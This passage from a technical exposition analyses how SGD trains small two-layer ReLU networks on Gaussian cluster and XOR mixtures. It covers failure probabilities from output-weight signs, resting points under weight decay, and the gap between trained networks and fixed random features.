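| 10 | 1.07, 1.01 | −0.81, −0.79 | 0.99, 0.92 | 0.50, 0.46 |
| 20 | 1.17, 1.16 | −1.12, −1.12 | 1.05, 1.04 | 0.52, 0.52 |
| limit | 1.18, 1.18 | −1.18, −1.18 | 1.05, 1.05 | 0.53, 0.53 |

With opposite signs, a second neuron that starts at half the strength of the first still reaches the same final size, because its own cluster keeps driving its growth until the error there falls to 20%. With equal signs, the first neuron's growth also lowers the error that drives the second. Both stop growing when their joint output is large enough, and the second neuron stays at half the strength of the first, so the starting ratio of v₁ to v₂ determines where on the quarter-circle training ends.

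The two runs look nearly the same for the first few units of time. Neuron 1 follows almost the same path in both, and an observer could not tell from its behaviour that the network is about to miss a cluster.

Two independent output weights have the same sign with probability ½, which is the failure probability that Ben Arous and colleagues obtain. It doesn't depend on the dimension. More data of the same kind doesn't change it either, because the solution to the equations for a failed run has already reached a fixed point.

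### Does the split survive noise?

Part of the argument holds for any λ. Under gradient descent with infinitely small steps, the data term of the gradient changes v_i² and ‖W_i‖² at the same rate, 2v_i E[r A_i (W_i·x)], and weight decay shrinks both by the same proportion. The difference v_i² − ‖W_i‖² can therefore shrink but never change sign. If |v_i| starts out larger than ‖W_i‖, v_i never reaches zero, so it keeps its initial sign.

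If both neurons' output weights stay positive throughout training, the score is never negative, wherever the hidden weights point, so the network can't give label 0 a probability above one half on any input. When the hidden weights start with length 0.1 and the output weights are standard normal, the output weights stay both positive or both negative in at least 42% of runs, however noisy the clusters are. This guarantee is only approximate for SGD with steps of order 1/d, because the correction from large steps lengthens W_i, but the correction is small when λ is large.

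Ben Arous and colleagues also checked the split by simulation. In the conference version of the paper, they trained 200 networks at d = 250, λ = 100 and β = 0.1, and compared the fraction that reached the optimal classifier with the predicted one half. They also plotted the final m₁ and m₂ alongside the two good points and the quarter-circles computed for infinite λ. They report that the predicted resting points match those at large finite λ and d.

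With 200 runs, the observed fraction varies by three or four percentage points by chance, so the experiment can support a value near one half but cannot detect a small difference from it.

Gaussian noise isn't essential either. Gheissari and Jagannath's universality result applies to smooth activations, such as a smoothed ReLU, when the means and initial weights are spread over many coordinates. Under these conditions, if starting in a given region leads the network to a bad solution under Gaussian noise, it also does so under other independent noise with the same variance and enough finite moments.

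### Stuck on the quarter-circle

A bad run might still recover later, since SGD is random and the deterministic equations describe only its average movement, which has stopped. Ben Arous and colleagues therefore multiplied distances from a point on the quarter-circle by √d and derived the random motion near that point, again for infinite λ.

The inputs carry no noise in this limit, so the only randomness is which cluster comes next. Suppose both neurons are on the positive quarter-circle, with v_i = m_i = a_i. An example from μ activates both. Its error is 2β, so it adds 2βδa_i to each v_i and m_i, and weight decay subtracts βδa_i, for a net change of +βδa_i. An example from −μ activates neither neuron, so only weight decay acts and the change is −βδa_i. Each SGD step therefore increases or decreases all four numbers by the same small proportion, with equal probability.

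The toss moves the weights towards or away from the origin, never along the curve. Ben Arous and colleagues call this diffusion degenerate because its covariance matrix, with entries β²a_i a_j, has rank one although four quantities could vary. Their plots of m₁ and m₂ at d = 250 and λ = 100 show the same one-dimensional jitter.

A drift opposes the jitter, because a network that is too large makes a smaller error and then loses weight to the penalty. (Ben Arous and colleagues print this drift with the wrong sign in their Proposition 4.3; taken literally, it would push the weights away from the curve.) With δ = 1/d, the two effects balance when the distance from the origin in the (v₁, v₂) plane fluctuates with a standard deviation of

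√(β / (4(1 − 2β)d)).

At β = 0.1 and d = 500 this is 0.008, against a radius of 1.18. The weights tremble in place.

Ben Arous and colleagues describe the quarter-circles as unstable, even though half of all starts converge to them. The instability is at the two ends, where one neuron has shrunk to zero. If that neuron acquires a small output weight of the opposite sign, it responds to the uncovered cluster, where the error is still one half, and grows at a rate of 1/4 − β until it reaches the missing mean. But a run in the middle of the curve has to reach an end first, and without noise it cannot move along the curve.

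Ben Arous and colleagues state that the crossing takes much longer at finite λ, but they do not estimate how long. The update rule shows why it should be slow. An example that activates both neurons applies the same linear operation to both, and so does an example that activates neither. Two neurons that point the same way, with output weights in the same proportion as their lengths, therefore keep that proportion exactly, whatever the noise. Only an example that activates one neuron and not the other can change it. Once both neurons point close to μ, such an example has to lie near the plane x·μ = 0. At λ = 100 that plane is ten standard deviations from either centre, so no realistic training run would include one. At λ = 4 it is only two standard deviations away, so escape is conceivable.

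### More neurons, a bias term and finite data sets

The sign argument extends to K hidden neurons, although Ben Arous and colleagues state the two-cluster result only for two. In the limit of infinite λ, neurons with positive output weights go to μ and share the error there, and those with negative output weights go to −μ and share the error there. If both groups have at least one member, each group grows until the sum of its v_i² equals C, and the score is again C(x·μ). Training fails only if all K signs agree, which has probability

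2 · (½)^K = 2^(1−K).

| Hidden neurons K | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of missing a mean | 100% | 50% | 25% | 12.5% | 0.8% | 0.003% |

Extra width therefore helps by making it likely that every mean has at least one neuron with the right sign. It does not improve the final classifier, since two well-placed neurons already compute the same function. Setting half the signs positive and half negative by hand would remove the failure at K = 2 without added width. The same kind of counting gives much worse odds for XOR, where each of four means needs a neuron with the right sign.

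The failure also depends on the missing bias term. Suppose the score includes a trainable constant b, without weight decay. On the positive quarter-circle the average residual is ½(0.2) − ½(0.5) = −0.15, so b begins to fall. The equations now have a resting point at b = −log 4 and v₁² + v₂² = 2 log 4, where the scores at the two centres are log 4 and −log 4. Both neurons still point at μ there, but both clusters get the right label with 80% confidence, just as in the good case. So a network can classify optimally without a neuron pointing at the second mean, and the one-half failure rate depends more on this architecture than on having two clusters.

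A similar sign rule holds for finite data sets. *Early Neuron Alignment in Two-layer ReLU Networks with Small Initialization* (Min, Mallada and Vidal, 2023) studies gradient descent with infinitely small steps on a fixed training set, with no weight decay. The paper assumes that any two inputs with the same label have a positive inner product and any two with different labels have a negative one. The networks start with |v_i| = ‖W_i‖, so the sign of each output weight never changes.

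They prove that every neuron with a positive output weight soon ends up in one of two states. Either it is active on all the positive examples and no negative ones, or it is silent on the whole training set and stays silent. A neuron in the first state is constantly pulled towards the sum of the positive examples, which points along the estimated class mean. Neurons with negative output weights behave the same way with the negative examples. Once each class has at least one such active neuron, the loss goes to zero in proportion to 1/t. The same condition separates good runs from bad ones above, for any width.

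The theorem requires an initialization that is exponentially small in the number of training examples. Its assumption on inner products is also restrictive for a Gaussian mixture. Two inputs from the same cluster have an inner product of 1 on average, with a standard deviation of about √(2/λ + d/λ²). At d = 250 and λ = 100, the standard deviation is 0.21, and nearly all pairs satisfy the assumption. At d = 1,000 and λ = 10, it is 3.2, and more than a third of the pairs from the same cluster have a negative inner product.

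Training on finite data also has a different endpoint. *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks* (Min, Zhu and Vidal, 2025) analyses the limit of the same kind of training, under the same condition on the inputs and for any width of at least the number of classes. Without weight decay the weights grow forever, so only their directions converge. With two classes, the neurons on the positive side converge to the direction that maximises the smallest inner product with any positive example, and those on the negative side do the same for the negative examples. These directions depend on the examples closest to the boundary, whereas a class mean weights all examples equally. Neurons that started out towards the estimated class means can therefore turn away from them later, even if every sign was right.

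## What happens when no straight line separates the classes?

With two clusters, the sign of a neuron's output weight determines which mean the neuron learns. In the XOR mixture, the sign only narrows it to two. The clusters at μ and −μ both have label 1, so a neuron with a positive output weight can converge to either, depending on its small random overlap with μ at initialization. A network with four neurons learns all four means only if each neuron converges to a different one, which usually doesn't happen.

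### Reaching the means, then drifting off them

Refinetti and colleagues studied this problem in 2021 with online SGD and squared error, using labels 1 and −1. Their equations track the overlap of every neuron with each of the four means, the inner products between weight vectors, and the output weights. Integrating them is slow, because a network with four neurons already has 26 equations. So they found the end state directly by using the symmetry of the XOR pattern to reduce the unknowns to two angles and two lengths. The predicted error for four neurons is close to that of the nearest-mean rule at every noise level they considered.

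The run shown in most detail has K = 8, d = 1,000, σ = 0.05 (λ = 400), a step size of 0.1/d and a weight decay of 0.01. The weights start in random directions. In the plane of the means, the weights of the eight neurons spread out and then settle at the four means. The average closeness of the weights to the means peaks after about 300 examples per dimension (300,000 examples), then declines slightly.

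Refinetti and colleagues explain the decline by the loss. Weights at the means give the best classifier, but they do not give the smallest squared error, which also penalises a score of 1.1 or 0.9 where the label is 1. A short calculation shows where the extra error comes from. Near the centre μ, the score of the ideal XOR network is

f = c(1 + z₁ − |z₂|),

where z₁ is the noise along μ and z₂ the noise along ν. The |z₂| is there because one of the neurons at ν and −ν is always slightly active. Now suppose that two neurons share each mean, and turn them 10 degrees apart from it, one to each side. At μ, one neuron from the pair near ν and one from the pair near −ν are now both active. They respond to z₂ with opposite signs, so the noise along ν cancels and the score depends on z₁ alone. With the best choice of c, the mean squared error falls from 0.0037 to 0.0025 at σ = 0.05.

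The turn does not affect accuracy, because the arrangement is still symmetric and the decision boundary stays on the diagonals. Weight decay opposes the turn, because the turned neurons partly offset one another and need longer weight vectors to produce the same score. So the calculation shows that the squared error is not minimized at the means, but it does not predict how far the weights drift in training with weight decay.

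### Thirty-nine places to stop

Ben Arous and colleagues instead use cross-entropy, for which the resting points lie exactly on the means when the clusters are tight. As with two clusters, they first let d go to infinity and then λ.

As at the small random start, a neuron with a positive output weight loses its overlap with ν and gains overlap with μ in whichever direction it already has. Each cluster now supplies a quarter of the examples instead of half, so the equations are those of the two-cluster problem with s_i/4 in place of s_i/2:

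d|m_i|/dt = (s_i/4) v_i − β|m_i|,

dv_i/dt = (s_i/4) |m_i| − βv_i.

Here s_i is again the probability the network assigns to the wrong label on the neuron's own cluster. Neurons with negative output weights do the same along the ν axis.

Growth stops when s_i = 4β. At β = 0.1 the network then gives the right label a probability of only 60% on every cluster that it covers, compared with 80% for two clusters. The neurons at one mean share the work, and their squared output weights add up to log((1 − 4β)/(4β)), which is 0.41 at β = 0.1. These points exist only for β below 1/8. (The published proposition gives this sum as logit(−4β), the logarithm of a negative number. The proof later uses the correct expression, −logit(4β).)

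With four neurons there are 22 summary statistics, and Ben Arous and colleagues find 39 connected sets of resting points. We can recover the count by asking how many of the four means have at least one neuron:

| Means found | Connected sets | Chance of ending there, K = 4 | Loss with penalty, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0% | 0.693 |
| 1 | 4 | 1.6% | 0.688 |
| 2 | 6 | 32.8% | 0.683 |
| 3 | 4 | 56.3% | 0.678 |
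| 4 | 24 | 9.4% | 0.673 |

When the network misses a mean, at least one neuron is spare. The spare neuron can gradually take over from any other neuron without changing the loss. Repeating such swaps can turn any assignment of neurons to given means into any other assignment to those means, so each choice of means gives a single connected set. When the network covers all four means, no neuron is spare, and the 4! = 24 ways of assigning neurons to means are isolated points, which are the only stable ones.

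At β = 0.1, a failure would be hard to notice from the loss column. A network that has missed one mean misclassifies about a quarter of the data, but its loss is only 0.005 higher than that of a perfect network. The gap is wider with less weight decay, about 0.13 per missed mean at β = 0.01.

### Why the chance of success is 3/32

Ben Arous and colleagues calculate the chance in two steps. Two of the four output weights must start positive and two negative, which has probability 6/16. If they do, the two positive neurons must have overlaps with μ of opposite sign, and the two negative neurons must have overlaps with ν of opposite sign, each with probability ½. The chance is therefore 3/32, or about 9.4%.

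Equivalently, each neuron lands on one of the four means at random, with equal probability, and training succeeds if no mean is left over. Mathematicians know this as the coupon collector's problem. For K neurons the chance of covering all four is

1 − 4(3/4)^K + 6(1/2)^K − 4(1/4)^K.

The second term subtracts the chance of missing each particular mean, and the last two correct for double-counting runs that miss several means. The paper writes the same quantity as a sum over the number of positive output weights.

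| Hidden neurons K | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of covering all four means | 9.4% | 23.4% | 38.1% | 62.3% | 87.5% | 96.0% | 98.7% |

If we added neurons one at a time until every mean had one, we would need 8.3 neurons on average. Each extra neuron reduces the chance of missing a mean by only about a quarter once K is large, compared with half when there are two clusters.

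To test the prediction for K = 4, Ben Arous and colleagues ran SGD 500 times at d = 500 and β = 0.1, with 100 examples per dimension, at several noise levels. They report that the fraction of runs with a correct assignment of neurons agrees with the predicted 3/32, or about 47 of 500 runs, give or take six or seven by chance.

A failed run does not recover by itself on this timescale. Suppose that both positive neurons sit at μ and both negative ones at ν. An example from μ enlarges the positive pair by a proportion 3βδ, while weight decay shrinks the negative pair by a proportion βδ. An example from ν does the reverse, and an example from −μ or −ν shrinks both pairs. The sizes of the two pairs therefore fluctuate and are negatively correlated, but neither neuron in a pair grows relative to the other, so neither moves to the mean that has no neuron. Simulations at d = 250 with λ = 100 and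 λ = 1,000 show this behavior.

### Extra neurons as lottery tickets

Ben Arous and colleagues call their width formula a rigorous example of the lottery ticket hypothesis, which Frankle and Carbin proposed in 2018. According to this hypothesis, a large random network trains well because it contains a small subnetwork that happened to start with good weights and could have learned the task alone.

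Part of the analogy is exact, because any four neurons with the right combination of signs, trained alone from the same starting weights, would reach an optimal classifier. Someone who knew μ and ν could pick out such a set before training. A wider network starts with more random neurons, so it is more likely to contain one.

But the XOR network has no losing tickets. A fifth neuron also goes to one of the means and contributes a share of the output there, in proportion to the square of its initial output weight. The original lottery ticket hypothesis also concerned sparse subnetworks that remain after pruning individual weights from deep networks, whereas the tickets here are whole neurons in a shallow network. The XOR result gives no reason to think that pruning works in deep networks because of cluster coverage.

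Choosing the initial weights carefully can also raise the chance of success without widening the network. At K = 4, setting two output weights positive and two negative by hand raises the chance from 3/32 to 1/4. If the two neurons with the same output sign also start with opposite weight vectors, W and −W, their overlaps with any direction have opposite signs. In the tight-cluster limit, four neurons then always cover all four means. This initialization doesn't require knowing μ or ν.

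Refinetti and colleagues had already found the same pattern in 2021. They trained 20 networks at each of several widths, with d = 800, λ = 10 and no weight decay, and counted how many approached the error of the nearest-mean rule. The fraction rose with K, while the final error of the successful networks did not change. They attributed the remaining error to points that noise moves into a neighbouring quadrant, which adding neurons cannot fix. They did not explain the higher success rate, but the coupon count gives a reason for it. Their experiments cannot test the formula closely, because with only 20 runs per width the observed fraction can be off by about ten percentage points, and they used a different loss.

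The formula also depends on the network having no constant term. Suppose a run at β = 0.1 has neurons at μ, ν and −ν but none at −μ, and we add a trainable constant b to the score, without weight decay. The average residual is ¼(0.4 + 0.5 − 0.4 − 0.4) = 0.025, so b begins to rise. The equations now have a resting point at b = 0.41, where the neurons at ν and −ν have doubled their contribution and the neuron at μ has vanished, leaving no neuron at either label-1 mean. The score there is b − 2b|x·ν|, which gives all four clusters the right label with 60% confidence. This classifies tight clusters perfectly, but the boundaries are two parallel lines instead of the diagonals, and at λ = 10 it would misclassify 8.5% of points instead of 2.5%.

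### The wait at the start

The 3/32 calculation depends on how the proof treats the initial overlaps. In the limit of infinite dimension, every overlap starts at exactly zero, and the equations for tight clusters are ambiguous there because a neuron with no overlap is on neither the side of μ nor the side of −μ. Ben Arous and colleagues resolve the ambiguity by treating each initial overlap as "0⁺" or "0⁻" with probability ½ each. A neuron at 0⁺ is active on the cluster at μ and silent on the one at −μ, so μ attracts it at full strength immediately.

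In practice, initial overlaps are of order 1/√d. A neuron with overlap m is active on a fraction Φ(√λ m/‖W‖) of the cluster at μ, so the fraction for a typical neuron depends on the ratio √(λ/d). At d = 250 and λ = 1,000 this ratio is 2, and a typical neuron is active on 98% of one cluster and 2% of the opposite one. The limit describes this case well. At d = 1,000 and λ = 10 the ratio is 0.1 and the fractions are 54% and 46%, so the two pulls nearly cancel, as they did in the calculation for a small random start.

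In that case the relative overlap m/‖W‖ grows exponentially, at a rate of about 0.1√λ |v|/‖W‖ per 1/δ examples. Weight decay shrinks m and ‖W‖ in the same proportion, so it doesn't affect their ratio. The neuron's side is effectively settled once the relative overlap reaches about 1/√λ, and to get there it must grow by a factor of √(d/λ). For λ = 10, |v| = ‖W‖ and δ = 1/d, this takes about 7 examples per dimension at d = 1,000 and about 18 at d = 1,000,000.

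The coin tosses still apply after this correction, because μ and −μ remain equally likely for each neuron. But the timescale changes, because leaving the saddle takes on the order of d log d examples and the limiting equations cover only a number proportional to d. Refinetti and colleagues avoided the same problem by starting their equations from a non-zero overlap. A proof for XOR from a random start has to follow SGD for longer than the limit theorem covers.

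### How many examples XOR requires

Glasgow (2023), in *SGD Finds then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks*, gave such a proof for a close relative of the XOR mixture. Each input coordinate is 1 or −1 at random, and the label depends on the product of two of them. The four combinations of these two coordinates correspond to the clusters. If we rescale the centres to length 1, the other coordinates contain noise at λ = 2, but the plane of the means contains none. A perfect classifier therefore exists, whereas the lowest possible error for a Gaussian XOR mixture at λ = 2 is 27%.

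Glasgow trains both layers together with ordinary SGD on the logistic loss and shows that the average loss goes to zero with d·polylog(d) examples (d times a power of log d). This number of examples is nearly optimal, since any method that treats all directions alike needs d examples, up to logarithmic factors. The proof splits training into two phases.

In the signal-finding phase the score is close to zero, so the neurons hardly interact. A neuron's component along its correct axis grows by a factor of about 1 + 0.4δ per step, and its component along the wrong axis shrinks at the same rate. The correct component takes about 8.7/δ steps to grow from 1/√d to order one at d = 1,000, and twice as many at d = 1,000,000. By the end of this phase, at least a tenth of all neurons point clearly towards each of the four centres.

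In the signal-heavy phase, the aligned neurons dominate. A neuron with a larger hidden vector gets a larger output weight, which makes its hidden vector grow faster, so the aligned neurons stay ahead of the others. The network also grows fastest towards the centre where its error is largest, which evens out the four scores. Glasgow notes that the argument would fail with fixed output weights, because the unaligned neurons might then grow as fast as the aligned ones.

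The theorem requires the width to be at least a power of log d. By the coupon formula, a network that wide almost surely has neurons for every mean, so the theorem is consistent with the 29/32 failure rate of four-neuron networks. Glasgow also uses batches of more than d fresh examples per step, which average away most of the noise, and leaves SGD with one example at a time as an open problem.

*Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* (Kou, Gu and colleagues, 2024) compares earlier proofs for SGD on this problem. Some needed about d² examples and at least d² neurons, while others needed only about d examples but infinitely many neurons, or d^d of them. The paper's own method needs d·polylog(d) examples and a constant number of neurons, but it changes the algorithm by using only the sign of each gradient coordinate, setting small coordinates to zero, and keeping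 the output weights fixed. This rule benefits from having the relevant directions lie along the coordinate axes, which ordinary SGD does not need.

Kou, Gu and colleagues also replace the ReLU by z², as does *Sharper Guarantees for Learning Neural Network Classifiers with Gradient Methods* (2024). The latter proves nearly perfect accuracy for mini-batch SGD after log d steps with about d examples each, up to logarithmic factors, and finds that 20 neurons are enough in simulation. The square makes an unlucky initialization less likely, because a neuron at μ responds equally to μ and −μ, so the network needs only one neuron for each label. By the counting argument for two clusters, the network fails if all K random output weights have the same sign, which happens with probability 2^(1−K). At K = 4 this is 12.5%, compared with 90.6% for the ReLU.

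### XOR labels without clusters

Braun and Imaizumi (2026) removed the clusters in *Neuron Block Dynamics for XOR Classification with Zero-Margin*. Their inputs come from a single Gaussian centred at zero, and the label depends on the quadrant of the first two coordinates. Many points then lie arbitrarily close to the boundary, so the part of Glasgow's proof that requires every point to be some distance from the boundary does not apply.

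The neurons still form four groups, which point along the diagonals of the quadrants. Individual neurons grow at different rates, so Braun and Imaizumi follow the total strength of each group and show that the four totals stay nearly equal. In a simulation with d = 600 and 400 neurons, the groups form as predicted and the decision boundary sharpens around the coordinate axes. Training also succeeds when the input is a Gaussian XOR mixture. In the original setting, the data are not concentrated at the centres of the four regions, so the labels alone can produce the four directions. The neurons still point at those centres, because the average of the points in each quadrant lies along its diagonal.

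Braun and Imaizumi again need only d·polylog(d) examples, but their bound on the loss shrinks like 1/√(log log d). That rate gives 0.62 at d = 1,000,000 and still 0.43 at d = 10^100, and the bound also includes an unspecified constant factor. Their accuracy guarantee is more informative, because it ensures that the trained network correctly classifies any point at a fixed distance from the boundary with probability close to 1.

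### A shortcut can keep the network from learning XOR

All these results assume that XOR is the only pattern in the data. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) add a third coordinate to Glasgow's data that agrees with the label except in a small fraction ε of examples. The data then form eight clusters, and a linear classifier that uses only the third coordinate is right on all but a fraction ε of the examples.

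As in the two-cluster case, the pull towards this shortcut does not depend on the dimension. For a neuron with output weight v_i, it is about v_i(1 − 2ε)/4 from the first step, while the pull towards the XOR directions starts at order 1/√d. The network therefore learns the shortcut while it would otherwise still be near the saddle. It then classifies most examples correctly with high confidence, so their residuals shrink, which weakens the pull towards the XOR directions.

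LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that if ε is much smaller than 1/log d, SGD ends with accuracy close to 1 on the examples where the shortcut agrees with the label and close to 0 on the rest. This happens even with a number of examples that would be enough, up to logarithmic factors, to learn XOR without the shortcut. In their example run, with d = 100, ten neurons and ε = 0.1, the shortcut component dominates in every neuron and the XOR components remain small.

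There is only preliminary evidence for the case where ε stays fixed as d grows. It suggests that the network eventually learns XOR, with some neurons devoted to the XOR directions and others still devoted to the shortcut.

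## How do noise and dimension change what is learned?

In the two-cluster and XOR problems, the neurons end up exactly at the means only when the clusters are infinitely tight. With noisier clusters, every SGD step adds some of the example's noise to the weights, so part of each weight vector stays outside the span of the means no matter how long training lasts. The size of this part depends on λ, the weight decay β and the step size. The dimension mostly affects how many examples training needs.

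### The part that stays outside the span

Suppose there are two clusters, the step size is c/d, and the network has found both means. For the neuron at μ, let v be the output weight and R⊥ the squared length of the part of its weight vector orthogonal to the span of the means. The correction for large steps adds (c/λ)v²B to R⊥ per unit of time, where B is the squared residual averaged over all inputs, counted as zero on inputs where the neuron is inactive. Weight decay removes 2βR⊥ per unit of time.

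For tight clusters, the neuron is active on one cluster, which is half of the inputs, and the residual there is 2β. So B = ½(2β)² = 2β², and the two rates balance when

R⊥ = cβv²/λ.

Since v = m at this resting point, R⊥/m² = cβ/λ. At c = 1, β = 0.1 and λ = 10 the ratio is 0.01, and the neuron points about 6 degrees away from μ.

Ben Arous and colleagues give the equations but not this ratio, which is derived from them to leading order in 1/λ. The derivation leaves out two effects. The gradient also shrinks R⊥ a little, because noise that reaches the score raises the loss. In the other direction, the residual varies within a cluster, and noisy points near the boundary increase B. Solving the resting-point equations numerically with both effects included gives the following values for c = 1 and β = 0.1.

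| λ | cβ/λ | R⊥/m², numerically | Angle between neuron and mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 2° |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.012 | 6° |
| 1 | 0.1 | about 0.2 | about 24° |

The formula is therefore accurate for tight clusters but off by a factor of two at λ = 1. It is less accurate when β is small. At β = 0.01 and λ = 10, it gives 0.001, while the numerical value is about 0.005. The gap arises because a few badly misclassified points account for most of the squared residual.

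The same ratio also follows because the neuron's weights are a fading average of the examples on which it was active. Weight decay shrinks old contributions by a factor of e every d/(cβ) steps, so this average is about as noisy as a plain average of n = d/(cβ) examples, or 10d examples at c = 1 and β = 0.1. The squared distance between a plain average of n examples and μ is d/(λn), which equals cβ/λ for this n.

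With a constant step size, online SGD stops getting closer to the mean after a few multiples of d/(cβ) examples, and only a smaller step or a smaller β brings it closer. In terms of the raw step size δ, the ratio is βδd/λ, so increasing the dimension tenfold without reducing δ makes the off-span part ten times as large.

The tilt reduces accuracy only slightly unless the noise is large. A linear classifier tilted by the angle in the table would misclassify 0.083% of points at λ = 10, compared with 0.078% for the best rule. At λ = 1, the error rates are about 18% and 15.9%.

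For XOR, the same calculation gives 4cβ/λ to leading order. A neuron at μ is active on all of its own cluster and on about half of the points around ν and −ν, and the residual has size 4β on all of them. The corrections are also larger than for two clusters: their relative order is 1/√λ instead of 1/λ.

### Noisy clusters in simulation and near λ = 1

Ben Arous and colleagues also trained 500 networks with d = 500 and β = 0.1 at several noise levels. The final values of m₁ and m₂ formed the same pattern as in the noiseless case, with two good points and two arcs of bad ones, and this pattern moved closer to its limiting position as λ grew. About half of the runs again ended with the two neurons on opposite sides.

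The equations also show that the product vm at the good solution shrinks as noise increases, from 1.39 in the noiseless limit to 1.30 at λ = 10 and about 0.7 at λ = 1. The weights end up smaller because noise makes large scores riskier.

The fraction of runs with m₁m₂ < 0 measures only whether the neurons ended up on different sides, not how close they are to the means, so a match at small λ is weaker evidence than a match at large λ.

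Ben Arous and colleagues describe λ of order 1 as the scale at which good resting points appear or vanish, but they do not locate a threshold. For two clusters, their equations have no threshold when training starts from a small initialization, because the initial pull of (v/4)μ does not depend on λ. So the network always picks up μ if β is below 1/4, and noise only limits how useful this is.

XOR is different, because the noise sends points from ν and −ν into the region where a neuron at μ is active. These points have the opposite label and push against the neuron. A small neuron that already points at μ, with |v| = ‖W‖, grows at the rate

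⅛(E|1 + z/√λ| − E|z|/√λ) − β,

where z is a standard normal variable. The first term is 0.125 for infinitely tight clusters, 0.093 at λ = 10 and 0.046 at λ = 1. At β = 0.1, then, the neuron shrinks if λ is below about 16. The loss is convex in the score, which rules out any other resting point away from zero, at least for small steps. A weight decay that is harmless for tight clusters therefore erases the whole network at λ = 10. This is consistent with the successful runs of Refinetti and colleagues at λ = 10, which used no weight decay.

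These results don't give a full theory for λ near 1, where the resting points have no simple formula. The most complete results are for networks without a hidden layer. *Local geometry of high-dimensional mixture models* (Ben Arous, Gheissari and colleagues, 2025) describes the curvature of the loss exactly for every fixed λ and every ratio n/d, including the thresholds in λ at which single eigenvalues of the curvature matrix split off from the rest. However, it derives the consequences for training only for logistic regression.

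### Why random neurons fail on XOR

We can see what training the hidden layer adds by comparing the fully trained network with one whose hidden weights stay at their random initial values. Training the second network fits only the output weights, which is a linear regression on P *random features*. In the limit of infinitely many features, this becomes a kernel method. Theorists call this "lazy" learning, and very wide networks with suitable initial weights behave similarly even when gradient descent trains every layer.

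A single random neuron carries very little information about an XOR label. If its weight vector W has length 1, the centre μ shifts the neuron's input W·x by about 1/√d, while the noise in W·x has standard deviation 1/√λ. For such a small shift, the neuron's average output changes almost linearly, by ½W·μ on the cluster at μ and by −½W·μ on the one at −μ. These changes cancel when averaged over the two clusters with label 1, and the same happens for label 0. Random features therefore map an XOR mixture to another XOR mixture, which linear regression on those features cannot separate.

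A small quadratic term survives. For the ReLU, the average outputs on the two labels differ by about

0.2√λ [(W·μ)² − (W·ν)²],

which is of order √λ/d. At d = 1,000 and λ = 10, this is typically about 0.004 standard deviations of the neuron's output. Pooling P neurons improves the ratio by about √P, so the regression needs P to be of order (d/λ)².

Refinetti and colleagues reach the same scale by computing the means and covariances of the features. Their predicted error depends only on the ratio of (d/λ)² to the number of features P, and curves for many values of d, P and the noise collapse onto one when plotted against this ratio. The derivation assumes that the number of examples n is much larger than P. For the opposite case, they rely on earlier work showing that the smaller of n and P matters, so the regression also needs about (d/λ)² examples. At fixed λ with n proportional to d, even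 a kernel method does no better than guessing once d is large. They describe these calculations as non-rigorous but say they could be proved.

By contrast, a trained network with only a few hidden neurons comes close to the oracle error with a number of examples proportional to d, up to a factor of log d for leaving the saddle. The table below gives numbers for this comparison at λ = 10. It uses the earlier estimate of the time at the saddle, with δ = 1/d and |v| = ‖W‖, and omits constant factors for the fixed features.

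| Dimension d | Examples to leave the saddle, trained network | Scale for fixed features, (d/λ)² |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7,000 | 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 110,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 100,000 | 1.5 million | 100 million |

Training the hidden layer has hardly any advantage over using fixed random features at d = 1,000, and the advantage becomes large only in higher dimensions. It also disappears when the clusters are tight enough. Refinetti and colleagues computed the random-feature error at d = 10,000 with P = 20,000, where the transition should lie at λ of about 70. Fixed features begin to work above that value, and well above it they also approach the oracle.

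They also trained both kinds of model, with ten hidden neurons in the trained network, in three settings:

- With means of fixed length, the trained network came close to the oracle, and the random features got closer to guessing as d increased.
- With means whose length grew like √d, both errors went to zero.
- With means that were long in one direction and of fixed length in another, the random features beat guessing, but their error stopped improving with d and remained above that of the trained network.

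In the last setting, the long direction pushes the neurons into the curved part of their response, so some of the XOR pattern becomes linearly separable. The short direction still keeps clusters with opposite labels close together.

### A mixture with no difference in means

Fixed features can also fall short when the classes have the same mean. *Limitations of Lazy Training of Two-layers Neural Networks* (Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues, 2019) studied two classes that are both centred at zero and differ only in their covariances, Σ − Δ and Σ + Δ. Δ is chosen so that the variances differ by at most order 1/√d in any direction. Much larger differences would make the classes easy to tell apart, and with much smaller ones no classifier would beat guessing.

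Ghorbani and colleagues compare random features, the neural tangent model and the best possible network of the same width. The networks use the square as their activation function and have width K proportional to d. The neural tangent model replaces the network with its linear approximation around the random start, so it fits Kd weights, while random features fits K. All three results assume unlimited data, so they concern what each model can represent, not how many examples it needs.

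For Σ = I, the formulas depend on different properties of Δ. Random features with no preferred direction respond only to the trace of Δ, the total variance difference over all directions. The neural tangent model fits Δ along the random directions of its initial weights. The best network uses its K neurons for the K directions in which the variances differ most. Applied to the Δ in their simulations, whose diagonal entries are 1, 1.5 or 2 divided by √d, the formulas give these squared errors (a model that ignores the input has error 1):

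| Width K | Random features | Neural tangent | Best network |
|---|---|---|---|
| d/2 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| d | 0.64 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| much larger than d | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

(The paper's summary formula for random features has 1 + 2K/d in a denominator where its Theorem 4 implies 1 + K/d. The table uses the theorem.)

The neural tangent model matches the best network at K = d, once its random directions span the whole space, so the gap between them here is due to limited width. Ghorbani and colleagues do not prove that SGD finds the best network for the mixture, but they expect a proof to be possible and prove convergence for a similar regression problem.

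The formula for random features also suggests why XOR is so hard for them, although XOR data do not meet the theorem's assumptions. The second moments of the two XOR classes differ by μμᵀ − ννᵀ, which has trace zero, so a model that responds only to the trace could not distinguish the classes.

### When the signal grows with the dimension

Both sample counts for XOR depend on d/λ, the ratio of the squared length of the noise vector to that of the mean. So far λ has been fixed while d grows. If λ grows in proportion to d, the mean is comparable in length to the noise, and a single example points roughly towards its cluster's centre. The estimate of μ from n examples then has a squared error of order 1/n, whatever the dimension. The critical step size, of order λ/d, also stops shrinking as d grows.

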